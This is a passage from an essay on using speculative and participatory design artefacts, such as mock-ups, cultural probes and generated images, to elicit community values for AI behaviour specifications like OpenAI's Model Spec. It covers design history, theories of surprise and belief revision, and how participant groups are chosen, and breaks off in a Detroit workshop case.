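# Using speculative artefacts to elicit community values for AI behaviour specifications, and where the method fails

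## Speculative design, participatory design and AI behaviour specifications

A speculative artefact is an image, object, scene, written case or working prototype of something that does not yet exist. Designers make them to get people thinking, not to sell or deploy them. An AI behaviour specification is a written statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The two have little shared history, but a practical difficulty connects them. Companies that write specifications want to know what the public thinks should go in them, and people often cannot say what they want from a technology until they have something like it in front of them.

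Designers have worked around that difficulty for about fifty years, in two traditions. Participatory design grew out of trade-union politics and focused on who makes decisions, while speculative design came from art schools and aimed to provoke debate. Someone gathering public views on AI might borrow methods from both, though not all of these methods were meant to produce evidence.

### Participatory design and the cardboard printer

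In participatory design, the people whom a system will affect help decide what it should be. The practice goes back to 1970, at four metal factories in Norway and Sweden. According to Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere*, computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers studied the effects of automation there in state- and union-sponsored programmes.

Early on, the participants did rather little designing. Workers feared that computers would reduce their control over their jobs, make the jobs less skilled or eliminate them. Kristen Nygaard, the Norwegian mathematician and computer scientist whose work set the pattern, wanted workers and union officials to learn enough about computing to argue their case when they bargained with management. This approach rested on the political claim that people affected by a design should have a say in it, so *Scandinavian Design*, a study of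 participation and skill, treats participatory design as a matter of democracy at work. The Scandinavian researchers also rejected the view that workplaces are fundamentally harmonious. They expected some conflicts to last despite good analysis, and they wanted the weaker side to be better equipped for them.

The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran in the first half of the 1980s, when computers were about to take over typesetting and page make-up at newspapers. Unions representing some 120,000 printers, typographers, lithographers and other skilled workers backed it. The researchers and the graphic workers had to specify a tool that neither group could picture. The researchers knew computing but not printing, and much of the workers' knowledge was manual and visual skill that they could not readily put into words. According to Bauhaus Dessau, the breakthrough came when the project introduced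 prototypes and mock-ups.

The mock-ups were crude. *Co-operative Design*, a twenty-year retrospective on the project, lists a cardboard laser printer, wooden mice, paper menus, and a box of waxed cards for modelling how to organise the work. Graphic workers carried out page make-up on the simulated equipment and worked out what they needed as they went. A typesetter who reached for the cardboard printer and found it in the wrong place, for example, would have discovered a requirement that an interview might well have missed. The mock-ups served to settle design decisions. The project also produced a pilot tool, which the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* used, although *Co-operative Design* rates the experience and the methods above the tool.

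Designers could easily adopt UTOPIA's cardboard mock-ups without the political support behind the project. *Designing Democracy* points out that UTOPIA depended on an unusual set of backers, including state-owned and union-owned companies and cooperatively owned newspapers, and probably would not have happened without them. These backers were ready to pay for what the workers asked for, or at least to try it out. Without such backing, the same mock-ups would still have drawn out preferences, but nobody would have had to act on them.

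### Objects made to provoke

Speculative design grew out of "critical design", a term the British designer Anthony Dunne coined in the late 1990s for objects that question the way things are. Its opposite, "affirmative design", covers nearly everything sold in shops. Dunne went on to develop the idea with Fiona Raby. One of their objects is a table with 25 small compasses set into its top, whose needles twitch when someone puts down a laptop or a mobile phone. Dunne and Raby lent the table and several companion pieces to volunteers, who lived with them at home and afterwards talked about the electromagnetic fields that electronic goods give off. The table gives people a reason to discuss something they had not noticed. Its makers wanted only that debate, and the table is of no use for deciding what furniture to manufacture. Speculative design applies the same approach to possible futures.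 Critics call it a privileged practice, preoccupied with the fears of comfortable people.

Design fiction places an invented object in an invented world and lets the audience infer the rest of that world. For example, the Near Future Laboratory's *TBD Catalog* (2014) presents the ordinary goods of a near future as a mail-order catalogue, and readers begin to ask what sort of society would buy them. Design fiction also aims to provoke debate, though often among engineers and designers, who may return to their own work with a different idea of where it leads.

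A provotype is a prototype built to provoke. The Danish computer scientist Preben Mogensen proposed the idea in 1992, within the Scandinavian tradition. Unlike in critical design, people try the object out in their own work. The trial leads to a design decision, as it did with the cardboard printer. For example, a hospital ward might try a rostering program that blocks every informal swap between nurses. The program would be unsuitable for permanent use, but after a week the nurses would know how much the ward had relied on swaps, and the designers of the real program would know to allow them.

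The compass table and the catalogue were finished before the audience saw them, so the audience could only respond. Cultural probes gave participants part of the making. In *Cultural Probes* (1999), Gaver, Dunne (the same Dunne as above) and Pacenti describe the probes they devised for a European Union project on technology that might give elderly people more of a presence in their communities. The project's three sites were a district of Oslo, a large planned estate near Amsterdam called the Bijlmer, and Peccioli, a village outside Pisa. At each site, the designers handed out clear blue plastic envelopes containing eight to ten postcards with questions on the back, about seven maps to mark up, a disposable camera with a list of pictures to take, an album for telling one's life story in six to ten photographs, and a diary for recording a week's television, radio and telephone calls. Some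 requests were plain, such as where in the world the person had been, and others were odd. The Italian group received a map labelled "if Peccioli were New York", with stickers of subjects ranging from the Statue of Liberty to people injecting drugs.

The participants posted the pieces back over about a month, and the designers replied with proposals. For the Bijlmer, they suggested a network of displays on which older residents could help their neighbours express values and attitudes. For Oslo, they proposed that the group send questions about social issues from the library to cafés and trams. For Peccioli, they proposed "radioscapes" of village talk and country sounds. The elders then suggested changes to the proposals. Many designers now go further, giving participants materials and asking them to make the artefact themselves, sometimes before anyone has decided what the project is for.

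Gaver and colleagues wanted the probes they gave the elders to produce "inspirational data", meaning material to stimulate their own imaginations, and they write that the probes "were not designed to be analyzed". They read the return rates in the same spirit. The Oslo group returned almost everything, the Bijlmer group a little over half, and the Peccioli group less than half. The designers took the Peccioli figure as a sign that well-meaning people were happily distracted by daily life, and found that useful for the design. A survey researcher would have called it non-response and worried about who was missing. The designers' best evidence that the probes had given them real insight is that the elders recognised themselves in the proposals. This is weak evidence, because people tend to be kind to visitors who have brought them gifts. The designers also say that they drew on their visits,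 on anecdotes and data from local coordinators, on their reading and on interests they already held, so nobody could tell from the outcome how much the probes had contributed.

None of this is a fault in the probes, given their purpose. When other researchers began to summarise probe returns and derive requirements from them, Gaver objected. He argued that a summary gives an average picture that may fit no individual and leaves out the strange items that are most useful to a designer, and that clear questions mostly produce answers the questioner already knew. Deriving a rule for an AI model from probe returns therefore uses them in a way that the inventors of the probes rejected. This use may still be legitimate, but it needs its own justification.

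### What a behaviour specification is and how it reaches a model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) is the fullest public account of how a company writes a specification. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how to produce it. Each rule or principle in such a document is a clause, and clauses in the Model Spec differ in rank. Hard rules rank highest. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override them, and they mostly forbid things, such as help with making a bomb. Defaults rank below hard rules. A user can change some defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only by an explicit instruction, while others, such as tone, shift with the context. OpenAI calls this scheme the chain of command. Under it, a user who asks the model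 to roast them should generally get the roast, because the request outranks a lower-level default against abuse.

Developers can apply a clause to a model in two ways. They can place the text in the model's input at run time, ahead of the user's words, or they can use it to train the model. In one common training method, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people or another model judge which answer fits the text best, and training makes answers of that sort more likely. The clause's wording matters a great deal when it is in the input. In training, the judgements matter at least as much as the wording, because the clause affects the model only through the way people or models applied it to thousands of examples.

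OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, but OpenAI says its primary audience is human: its own staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, who need a common text to argue over. OpenAI also admits that its models do not fully match the document. Training can lag behind a revision or teach something nobody intended, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A community could therefore get the clause it wanted into the specification without the model behaving as the clause requires.

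OpenAI justifies asking the public by arguing that intelligence does not settle questions of value. A very capable model can find the right answer to a mathematics problem, but what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on trade-offs over which reasonable people differ. If those words were the only rule, the model would have to draw every boundary itself, and people would have nothing to debate. A published text also lets people tell whether a behaviour is an error or a policy, and direct their complaints accordingly. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, including a public survey.

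OpenAI's process only weakly reflects the Scandinavian claim. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of people from across the company approves the final text. The public can only comment. A participatory designer of the 1970s would have called this consultation and asked who was bargaining for the users.

### What a specification built on values needs to know

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains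 that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company has also invited the public to say where it disagrees with the balance the new text strikes.

The dispute is about how to balance the five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that few people would object to any of them and that they frequently conflict. A poll on whether a model should be honest, or act with care, would be nearly unanimous and so would not help in writing the specification. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in hard cases. Yet OpenAI had written in March that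 a specification should sharpen disagreements, and that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure.

The rank of a clause can matter as much as its content. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision moved the clause on controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the top level, which no user can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. The practical difference may be small, but a survey of whether people approve of controlling side effects would have given the same result before and after the change.

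Specification writers need values data to tell them more than which of two answers people prefer. Values data here means recorded judgements, reasons or choices that serve as evidence of what people think an AI system should do. Suppose a man shows a model the dull eulogy he has written for his mother, an hour before the funeral, and asks whether it is any good. A group of residents compares a candid reply with a kind one, and most choose the kind one. That result is hard to use without their reasons. One resident explains that the man has no time left to change anything, while another thinks nobody should ever criticise a eulogy. If the funeral were next week, these two would disagree, though they voted the same way. Specification writers also need to know whether the residents would put kindness above honesty in general, or only where honesty can do no good. OpenAI's specification partly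 addresses this question: it lets the model be polite but does not let it tell white lies that could work against the user's interest. The residents' reasons would show whether they had rejected that position or had met a case to which it does not apply.

Letting a model use more judgement does not remove the need to consult people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has made. The same rule should apply to communities. A model or company that predicts what a group would conclude after careful thought should not treat that prediction as the group's conclusion before the group has done the thinking.

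A speculative artefact is one of many ways to elicit a group's values. It costs more than a questionnaire and is harder to repeat, so it is worth using only if it produces better data about those values. Four standards define "better" without favouring any method in advance. The data should represent the community, so that the views in it, including minority views, are those of the people the specification clause will affect and appear in roughly their true proportions. It should be stable, so that the same people, asked again a month later, would give much the same answers unless they had learned something relevant. It should predict judgements on new cases, so that a clause written from it gives results the community accepts in situations nobody had discussed. Finally, it should reflect the people rather than the procedure, so that a different facilitator, artefact or order of questions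 would have brought out the same values.

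## Why a gap between the imagined and the produced artefact might reveal values

An expectation gap is the difference between what a participant imagined before seeing an artefact and what the artefact showed. The claim that such gaps are useful comes from one small study. In *When happy accidents spark creativity*, Epstein, Schroeder and Newman (2022) concluded that people gained new insight because a computer-generated picture differed from the one they had imagined. If they are right, an artefact that surprises participants may be more useful to specification writers than one that matches the participants' wishes.

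### The Media Lab study

On 8 October 2021, Epstein and colleagues ran an exercise at a party-like event at the MIT Media Lab. The theme was solarpunk, an art style that depicts near futures in which people have adapted to climate change and live in harmony with nature. Participants paired up, and each picked one of 20 sectors, such as money, oceans, fashion or civil rights. Each pair imagined a better future where their two sectors met, wrote the vision on a paper leaf, taped it to a stalk with a flower and added it to a "solarpunk garden". More than 64 people produced 32 visions.

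The researchers then generated images from the visions with VQGAN+CLIP, an early text-to-image model that produced loose pictures, often hard to make out. Between 30 March and 11 April 2022, nearly six months after the event, Schroeder interviewed ten people about ten different visions, for 15 to 20 minutes each. Each person looked at four images in random order, one from their own prompt and three from other people's, and tried to pick out their own. Schroeder then told them which image was theirs and asked what they saw in it, whether it differed from what they had expected, and how they might reword the prompt.

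Nine of the ten picked the right image, where guessing would have averaged two or three. The pictures therefore had a recognisable connection to the words. Even so, seven people found their image partly or substantially different from what they had imagined. Four gained ideas for carrying out their vision, and four made unexpected connections to other subjects. Three gained nothing and thought the image too abstract to be useful. (These groups add up to eleven, so at least one person gained both an idea and a connection.)

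One vision was of "biophilic vertical gardens", or planted walls, along neighbourhood roads. The participant had imagined a wall with visible pumps and tubes, because such gardens need complicated engineering, but the wall in the image seemed to be natural rock. The participant decided that a working garden wall could also look natural, and that this would be better than exposed pipes. The image also had something like a kerb in one corner, and the participant suggested asking next time for a "neighborhood path" instead of a road, to get a pedestrian street.

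Another vision combined oceans with relationships and called for public places with sea views that would build solidarity. The model drew people on something like sand, with no sea. This surprised the prompt's author, who had mentioned the ocean twice. But the image was full of people together, which led the author to think about how much organising in a public space depends on relationships. Epstein and colleagues call this a happy accident because the model's failure was useful.

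Both participants came away with new ideas, but it is less clear that either idea revealed a value. The garden prompt already included beauty, and the image suggested a better way to achieve it. The ocean pair had started with relationships as one of their two sectors. A better candidate is the participant who wrote "Holistic traditional medicine as an art form". She noticed hands throughout her image and thought they emphasised human labour, which she had not much associated with the subject. This was a new consideration, but she did not conclude from it what anyone should do.

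The study had no comparison group. The same ten people might have had as many new ideas after rereading their own leaf, looking at a stranger's picture or talking to an interviewer for fifteen minutes. The researchers interviewed only people who still remembered their vision, and these were probably the people who cared most about it. All ten came from one technology-minded community, and they were discussing utopias, not the behaviour of an AI model. Participants had not written down what they imagined before they saw the image, so they had to reconstruct the gap from memory with the picture in front of them. The paper also does not report whether the seven people who saw a difference were the ones who gained ideas, which matters for the claim that the difference caused those ideas. Epstein and colleagues had expected the images to help by making visions concrete, and they emphasised unexpected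 differences only after hearing the interviews. Their conclusion is best treated as a hypothesis to test on other people.

The researchers also worried that better technology would remove the effect, because more realistic image models tend to give less varied results, and systems such as DALL-E 2, then new, might lack the quirks that had set people thinking. Image models have since become far more faithful to their prompts. The ocean example depends on a bad picture, but a faithful model could still produce the gap in the garden example. The garden prompt never mentioned pumps or tubes, so a rock wall satisfied it completely, even though the participant had pictured something else. A model that always draws the most typical garden wall would produce this gap less often. People can also be dissatisfied with an accurate image. *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects* (2024) describes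 public-space sessions in which one participant felt that an accurate image of a square had missed her cultural heritage.

### Materials that "talk back"

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think at work, offered one explanation of why an unexpected result can be informative. In *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*, he follows an architecture student called Petra who cannot fit her design for an elementary school to the contours of a slope. Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her sketches and tries imposing a regular geometry on the irregular site instead, to see what happens. Three L-shaped classrooms now step down a slope that falls 15 feet, with about five feet between levels. Quist notices that five feet is roughly the height of the tallest child, so these spaces could become nooks. A gallery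 that Petra had thought of as only a passage turns out to be the most important part of the plan.

Neither of them had set out to design nooks. Quist saw them in the drawing and liked them. Schön says that the situation "talks back" to the designer, meaning that in anything complex, a move has effects beyond the one intended. A designer who sees those effects may change the goal as well as the method.

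Schön gave a further example in an interview that Bennett published as *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (1996). Engineering students at MIT used two programs. One, a tutor that corrected their mistakes, bored them. The other, Growltiger, let them draw a bridge, put a load on it and watch it bend. The students kept getting results they could not explain. A student might find, for example, that removing material made a structure stiffer, and go back to the equations to find out why.

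Growltiger's surprises were worth studying because the program calculated the forces correctly. An image generator's output has no such guarantee. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to use generative AI to develop an idea for an AI product, each starting from a value they chose. They argue that Schön's account needs changing for such tools, because the model interprets what the designer wants and brings in assumptions from its training. If someone asks for a picture of a respectful assistant and gets a smiling young woman in a headset, the surprise may be due mostly to the model's training data. The picture is no guide to what a respectful assistant would actually be like, but the surprise can still be useful. *AI-Generated 3D Environments as Speculative Mediators in More-Than-Human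 Design* (2026) suggests that a model's defaults may expose people's own assumptions by contrast.

The 18 designers were also better at recognising possible harms than at describing what it would mean to fulfil the value they had chosen. If the public is similar, asking people what is wrong with a flawed artefact should produce more than asking them to describe a good one. But Schön's designers made a series of moves and looked at the result of each, while the Media Lab participants wrote one prompt and saw one image months later, so they went through only the first step of the process he describes.

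### Tacit knowledge

A second explanation is that people cannot put into words everything they know about what they want. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he points out that a cyclist may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how cyclists keep their balance. Recognising a face is similar. British police at the time had a file of slides showing 550 facial features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when he saw photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about.

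Someone who cannot define condescension may likewise notice it at once in an AI model's reply, and may notice it in a full conversation but miss it in a one-line summary. Designers have drawn on Polanyi for this reason. *From User Centered to Participatory Design* distinguishes what people say from what they do and what they make, and treats their dreams of the future as tacit knowledge that can reveal needs they do not yet recognise. A questionnaire mainly collects what people say, whereas an artefact lets them judge whether it matches what they meant.

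Specification writers need people's reasons as well as their reactions, and tacit knowledge makes those reasons hard to elicit. Polanyi describes experiments in which subjects saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. A resident who dislikes a model's reply might similarly blame its length when the trouble was its tone. A facilitator can test this by shortening the reply without changing its tone. If the resident still dislikes it, length was probably not the reason.

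The comparison with faces is limited because the police could check whether Gold was the man Fuchs had met, but nobody can look up whether a reply is respectful. The explanation from tacit knowledge also assumes that the resident already had a standard and applied it. A resident who formed the standard on the spot, because of the artefact, might react in the same way.

### Reflective equilibrium

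The philosopher John Rawls described a method that does not require people to start with settled values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of argument and theory. A person starts with judgements, often about particular cases, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person may revise either. They reach equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree.

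Suppose a resident believes that a model should always give a candid opinion. She then reads a candid reply given to the man with the dull eulogy an hour before his mother's funeral, and finds it cruel. She could add an exception for cases where candour can do no good, or she could keep the principle and decide that the reply was right after all, because he asked. On this account, the gap is valuable because it exposes a conflict between two of her beliefs, which she then has to resolve. The specification writer cannot tell from her reaction alone which option she will choose.

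Philosophers distinguish a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that fit their initial judgements and corrects a few inconsistencies. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant background theories, and any of their initial judgements may change. Nobody could complete the wide version. A session that shows residents one artefact and asks for a rule is closer to the narrow version, although a facilitator can widen it by introducing a rule that nobody has proposed.

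Rawls admitted only "considered" judgements to the process, meaning those of people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. A speculative artefact that shocks people may produce vivid reactions that Rawls would set aside, at least until the participants had calmed down. He also proposed discarding hesitant judgements. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that someone who wants to describe people's moral capacities has no good reason to leave out some of their moral judgements. Raz's view seems better for AI, since most people's first judgements about an unfamiliar technology will be hesitant.

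An artefact also differs from the thought experiments philosophers use for the same purpose. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, warn against confusing the two. In a thought experiment, a philosopher fixes a hypothetical case, varies the relevant conditions and deduces what follows from a proposition. Speculative methods invite people to imagine a whole world. A rich scene is better at bringing out concerns its makers had not thought of, but any of its many details could be responsible for the reaction. Once a scene has produced an interesting objection, it makes sense to strip the case down and change one detail at a time, as a philosopher would.

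### Separating surprise from revision

All three explanations involve people changing their minds, or at least finding out what they think. Two quantities from information theory help distinguish this from being startled.

The first is surprisal, which measures how improbable an event was. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* gives the usual formula, in which *p* is the probability that the observer's expectations gave to the event:

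surprisal = −log₂ *p*(output)

An output with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Revision means a change in what the participant endorses. Suppose a housing association wants its AI assistant to "be respectful" and asks a tenant what she takes that to mean. She divides her confidence, or credence, among three readings: 0.70 for courteous language, 0.20 for leaving people to make their own decisions and 0.10 for following the customs of the person's community. She then reads an invented scene in which an 82-year-old man asks the assistant how to give notice on his flat. The assistant answers with perfect courtesy and tells him to ask his daughter first. The tenant finds this insulting, and her credences move to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The relative entropy of the new credences from the old ones measures the size of the move:

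0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.70) + 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.20) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.37 + 0.95 + 0 = 0.58 bits

Suppose the assistant had answered in garbled Latin. If the tenant had given that a one-in-a-thousand chance, its surprisal would be about 10 bits. Her credences would presumably not have changed, so the relative entropy would be zero.

In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi propose relative entropy as the proper definition of surprise and make the same point about outliers. An event that is very improbable under every hypothesis does not help an observer choose between them. The standard example is static on a television screen, where each pattern of dots is very improbable but the viewer soon has nothing to learn from it. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the "snow-screen paradox". When Itti and Baldi tracked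 the eye movements of eight people watching video clips, 72% of gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average by their definition. This finding does not support using the measure for values, because it concerns where people look and was calculated with simple models of patches of the image. For the tenant, relative entropy is just a convenient measure of the distance between two sets of numbers.

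The figure depends on the order of comparison, since measuring the old credences from the new ones gives 0.54 bits. It is infinite if the tenant adopts a reading to which she had originally given no credence. An average across a group can be large even when half the members have moved one way and half the other, leaving the group's overall view unchanged. Anyone who reports the figure should therefore report the credences too.

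More importantly, the figure of 0.58 bits measures how far the tenant's view moved, not whether it moved for a good reason. It would be the same whether she had realised that someone can be courteous and still treat a grown man as a child, had been thinking of a quarrel with her own daughter, or had noticed that the facilitator disliked the reply.

Either measure needs a record of what the participant expected or believed beforehand, which the Media Lab study lacked. Some evidence suggests that making a prediction matters in itself. *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* reports that children's pupil dilation, a sign of surprise, tracked how much an event should have changed their beliefs, but only when they had predicted the outcome first. Surprisal did not match their responses in either condition. Children looking at physical events are very different from adults judging an AI model, but asking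 participants to write down their expectations takes little effort.

People can be surprised by a generated image without revising what they meant to make. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, had 29 people build a collage of ten images of a subject such as "a gun owner" or "World War II". Participants started with a plain image generator, then tried to improve the collage with three others. One silently rewrote their prompts to vary people's ethnicity and gender, another suggested more detailed prompts, and the last offered contested interpretations drawn from Wikipedia, with reasons. When participants added an image, it was one they had already intended to make 98% of the time with the plain generator, 95% with the silent rewriting, 90% with the detailed suggestions and 67% with the contested interpretations. Images that came without an explanation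 were often unexpected, but people tended to reject them. One participant said that racially diverse pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked like modern people in the wrong period.

With the contested interpretations, another participant saw images based on Haiti's declaration of independence and realised that "the Declaration of Independence" need not mean the American one. Outright changes of this sort made up only 4% of the images added, and they occurred with no other interface. The result suggests that an unexpected image changes people's intentions more when they can see a reason for it, but it does not show that the changes were improvements. The system had instructions to challenge the picture an average person would have in mind, and it phrased its reasons as "you may assume..., but...", which is a way of persuading people as well as informing them.

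### What caused the gap

Whether a gap reveals anything about values depends on its cause. The four main possibilities are a generator error, an ambiguous instruction, an unforeseen consequence and a conflict between values.

A generator error occurs when the model fails to follow a clear instruction. The missing ocean is one example, and a housing assistant that invented a tenant's rent would be another. The gap is evidence about the model. What the participant goes on to say may be worth recording, as the remarks about relationships were, but a different error might have prompted different remarks. Better models should make these gaps rarer, and a specification writer would lose little as a result.

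An ambiguous instruction can produce a result the participant did not intend. "Be respectful" can mean courtesy or deference to people's own decisions, and the tenant found out which she cared about more when the two conflicted. Many ambiguities reveal no such preference and need only better wording, but it can be hard to tell which kind is present. The garden participant who replaced "road" with "path" may have been correcting a description or expressing a view about cars.

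Sometimes the artefact shows exactly what people asked for, and they find they do not want it. Suppose tenants ask for an assistant that remembers what they tell it, so that nobody has to explain an illness twice. In the scene they are shown, a tenant's new partner picks up the shared tablet and the assistant asks how the chemotherapy is going. Tenants who now want limits on its memory have revealed something about how they weigh privacy against convenience that their original request did not show. This is good evidence about their values if the consequence is realistic. But the scene's writer invented that consequence, and the tenants' objection would not apply to the real system if it kept a separate account for each person.

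People's values can still conflict after they have foreseen everything. Suppose a tenant tells the assistant in confidence that he has disconnected the smoke alarm in a shared hallway. Participants who wanted the assistant to protect both confidences and safety had imagined a reply that did both, but there may be no such reply. Their choice shows which value they put first in this case, and a split among them shows a disagreement that the clause's drafters will have to deal with. This is the most useful evidence a gap can provide for a specification whose values often conflict.

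A facilitator can often identify the cause of a gap with a few simple checks. Producing the artefact again from the same instruction will remove many errors. If the gap remains, the participant can rewrite the instruction. If the new wording resolves the complaint without giving up anything they wanted, the old wording was probably ambiguous. A participant who keeps the instruction but adds an exception has probably met an unforeseen consequence. One who rewrites it several times, and objects to each version for a different reason, probably holds two values that conflict in this case. Producing the artefact again doesn't help when the model has a consistent bias. After seeing ten pictures from a model that always draws nurses as women, the participant may conclude that this is what the instruction means.

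## Choosing the question, the participants and their authority

Before anyone builds an artefact, the organiser has to decide which clause to ask about, whom to invite and how much authority their answers will have. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, even if the session goes well.

### A question people can judge from what they see

The method suits clauses whose results appear in a single exchange that an ordinary person can read and judge. Such clauses might cover tone, when an assistant should refer someone to a human, or disclosure, such as whether a housing association's assistant should warn tenants that it keeps their messages. Suppose a tenant who owes three months' rent writes to the assistant at eleven at night. In one version of the scene, the assistant works out a repayment plan with her immediately. In the other, it tells her that a housing officer will ring in the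 morning. Other tenants can read both versions, imagine a neighbour in her place, and explain which they would want.

Rare catastrophes are a poor subject for speculative artefacts, because the decision depends largely on how likely the catastrophe is, and a scene doesn't show that. If residents are asked how much a model should tell people about growing dangerous bacteria, a scene of an epidemic will push them towards wanting the model to refuse, while a scene of a student who fails an exam because the model would not explain basic biology will push them towards wanting it to answer.

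Some harms appear only across millions of users. An assistant might help every tenant write a firm, polite complaint letter that the tenant is happy with. If landlords then received thousands of nearly identical letters and began to ignore them, no single conversation would show the problem.

Technical trade-offs are also difficult, but an organiser can often separate the value judgement from the engineering. Residents cannot say how sensitive a filter for talk of self-harm should be, because that depends on error rates that engineers have to measure. But they can read one scene in which the filter interrupts a tenant who was joking and another in which it misses a tenant who was serious, and say how much worse the second mistake is. Engineers can use that judgement when they set the filter.

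People also need to know what they could ask for. *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which draws on federal programmes in poor American neighbourhoods, describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them answered without knowing their options and assumed that a small request was most likely to succeed. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Tenants who see two versions of an assistant may likewise choose the better one without realising that they could have asked for another housing officer.

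*Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in Ocean View, a poor township in Cape Town, on the future of AI. One participant asked whether 50 rand should go towards the robot or bread. The researchers acknowledge that their focus on AI may have steered people towards technological solutions, and they recommend more open prompts.

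A good consultation can change the question. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who assumed that residents paying high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

### Whom to invite, and what a small group can speak for

The community should include everyone the clause will affect, which is often more people than will use the model. If tenants can report noise through the assistant, the neighbours they complain about have an interest in how it words the report. Companies tend to overlook such people. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 32% said their system affected people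 who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people. Two interviewees in *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, also said that companies often bring in subject experts instead of lay people.

An open invitation is the cheapest way to recruit, but it attracts people who already care about the subject and have time to attend. Random selection reduces that bias, although it costs more and many of those selected will decline. Deliberative polls use random selection with much larger samples. Partnership with a community organisation can reach people who would ignore a letter from a university or a technology company, but the group will resemble the organisation's membership. Oluwatuyi and colleagues recruited through two local organisations and say that their findings cover only people connected with them.

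Groups in this kind of work usually have between 10 and 40 members. Such a group can reveal much of the range of concerns in a community, but not how common each one is. If a share *p* of the community holds a concern, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in ten holds a concern, the chance that a random group includes at least one of them is 65% with 10 people, 92% with 24 and nearly 99% with 40. Estimating how common a view is in the community is much harder. If 12 people in a random group of 24 prefer one reply, the share in the whole community could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Even that estimate isn't justified for a group recruited by a partner organisation, because its members were not chosen at random.

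By the same formula, a random group of 24 has only a 38% chance of including anyone who holds a concern shared by one person in fifty. When a clause bears heavily on a small minority, such as tenants hiding from a violent partner, the organiser should deliberately invite some of them. Even then, someone who holds the concern may not voice it.

Groups also shrink between workshops. In Ocean View, 24 people came to the first workshop in October 2024, 18 to the second and 12 to the third in February 2025. Oluwatuyi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to caring duties and irregular work. They chose not to recruit replacements because they wanted everyone present to have followed the earlier discussions. By the third workshop, when the group designed its proposals for the whole community, it had lost people whose circumstances an assistant might most need to accommodate. The proposals included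 a translator that spoke Afrikaaps, the local form of Afrikaans, and a digital helper that worked offline. The group's wish for its own language came up repeatedly, but these workshops could not establish what proportion of Ocean View shared it.

### How a group in Detroit settled on a shared vision

A group's final position may differ from anything its members believed when they arrived. Lu, Wikstrom and Dillahunt (2024), in *Contamination, Otherness, and Negotiating Bottom-Up Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Participatory Speculative Design*, studied this process among working-class residents of Detroit. In August and September 2021, they worked with Detroit Action, a grassroots organisation that campaigns for working-class residents of colour, to run five weekly two-hour online workshops on what a fairer local economy might look like.

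Twenty-four people took part, and 17 came to at least three workshops. Thirteen were Black, 14 were women, and the average age was 45. Of the 15 who gave their household income, nine reported less than $30,000 a year. They also shared the organisation's abolitionist aim of replacing heavy policing with mutual aid, so they were not a cross-section of the city.

In the first week, a participant the researchers call Morgan spoke about having done sex work and wanted a future in which sex workers were safe. Morgan had hesitated to speak for fear of derailing the discussion. Kimberly, a single mother, later said that Morgan's comments had surprised her because she had never considered sex workers. She then read about the subject.

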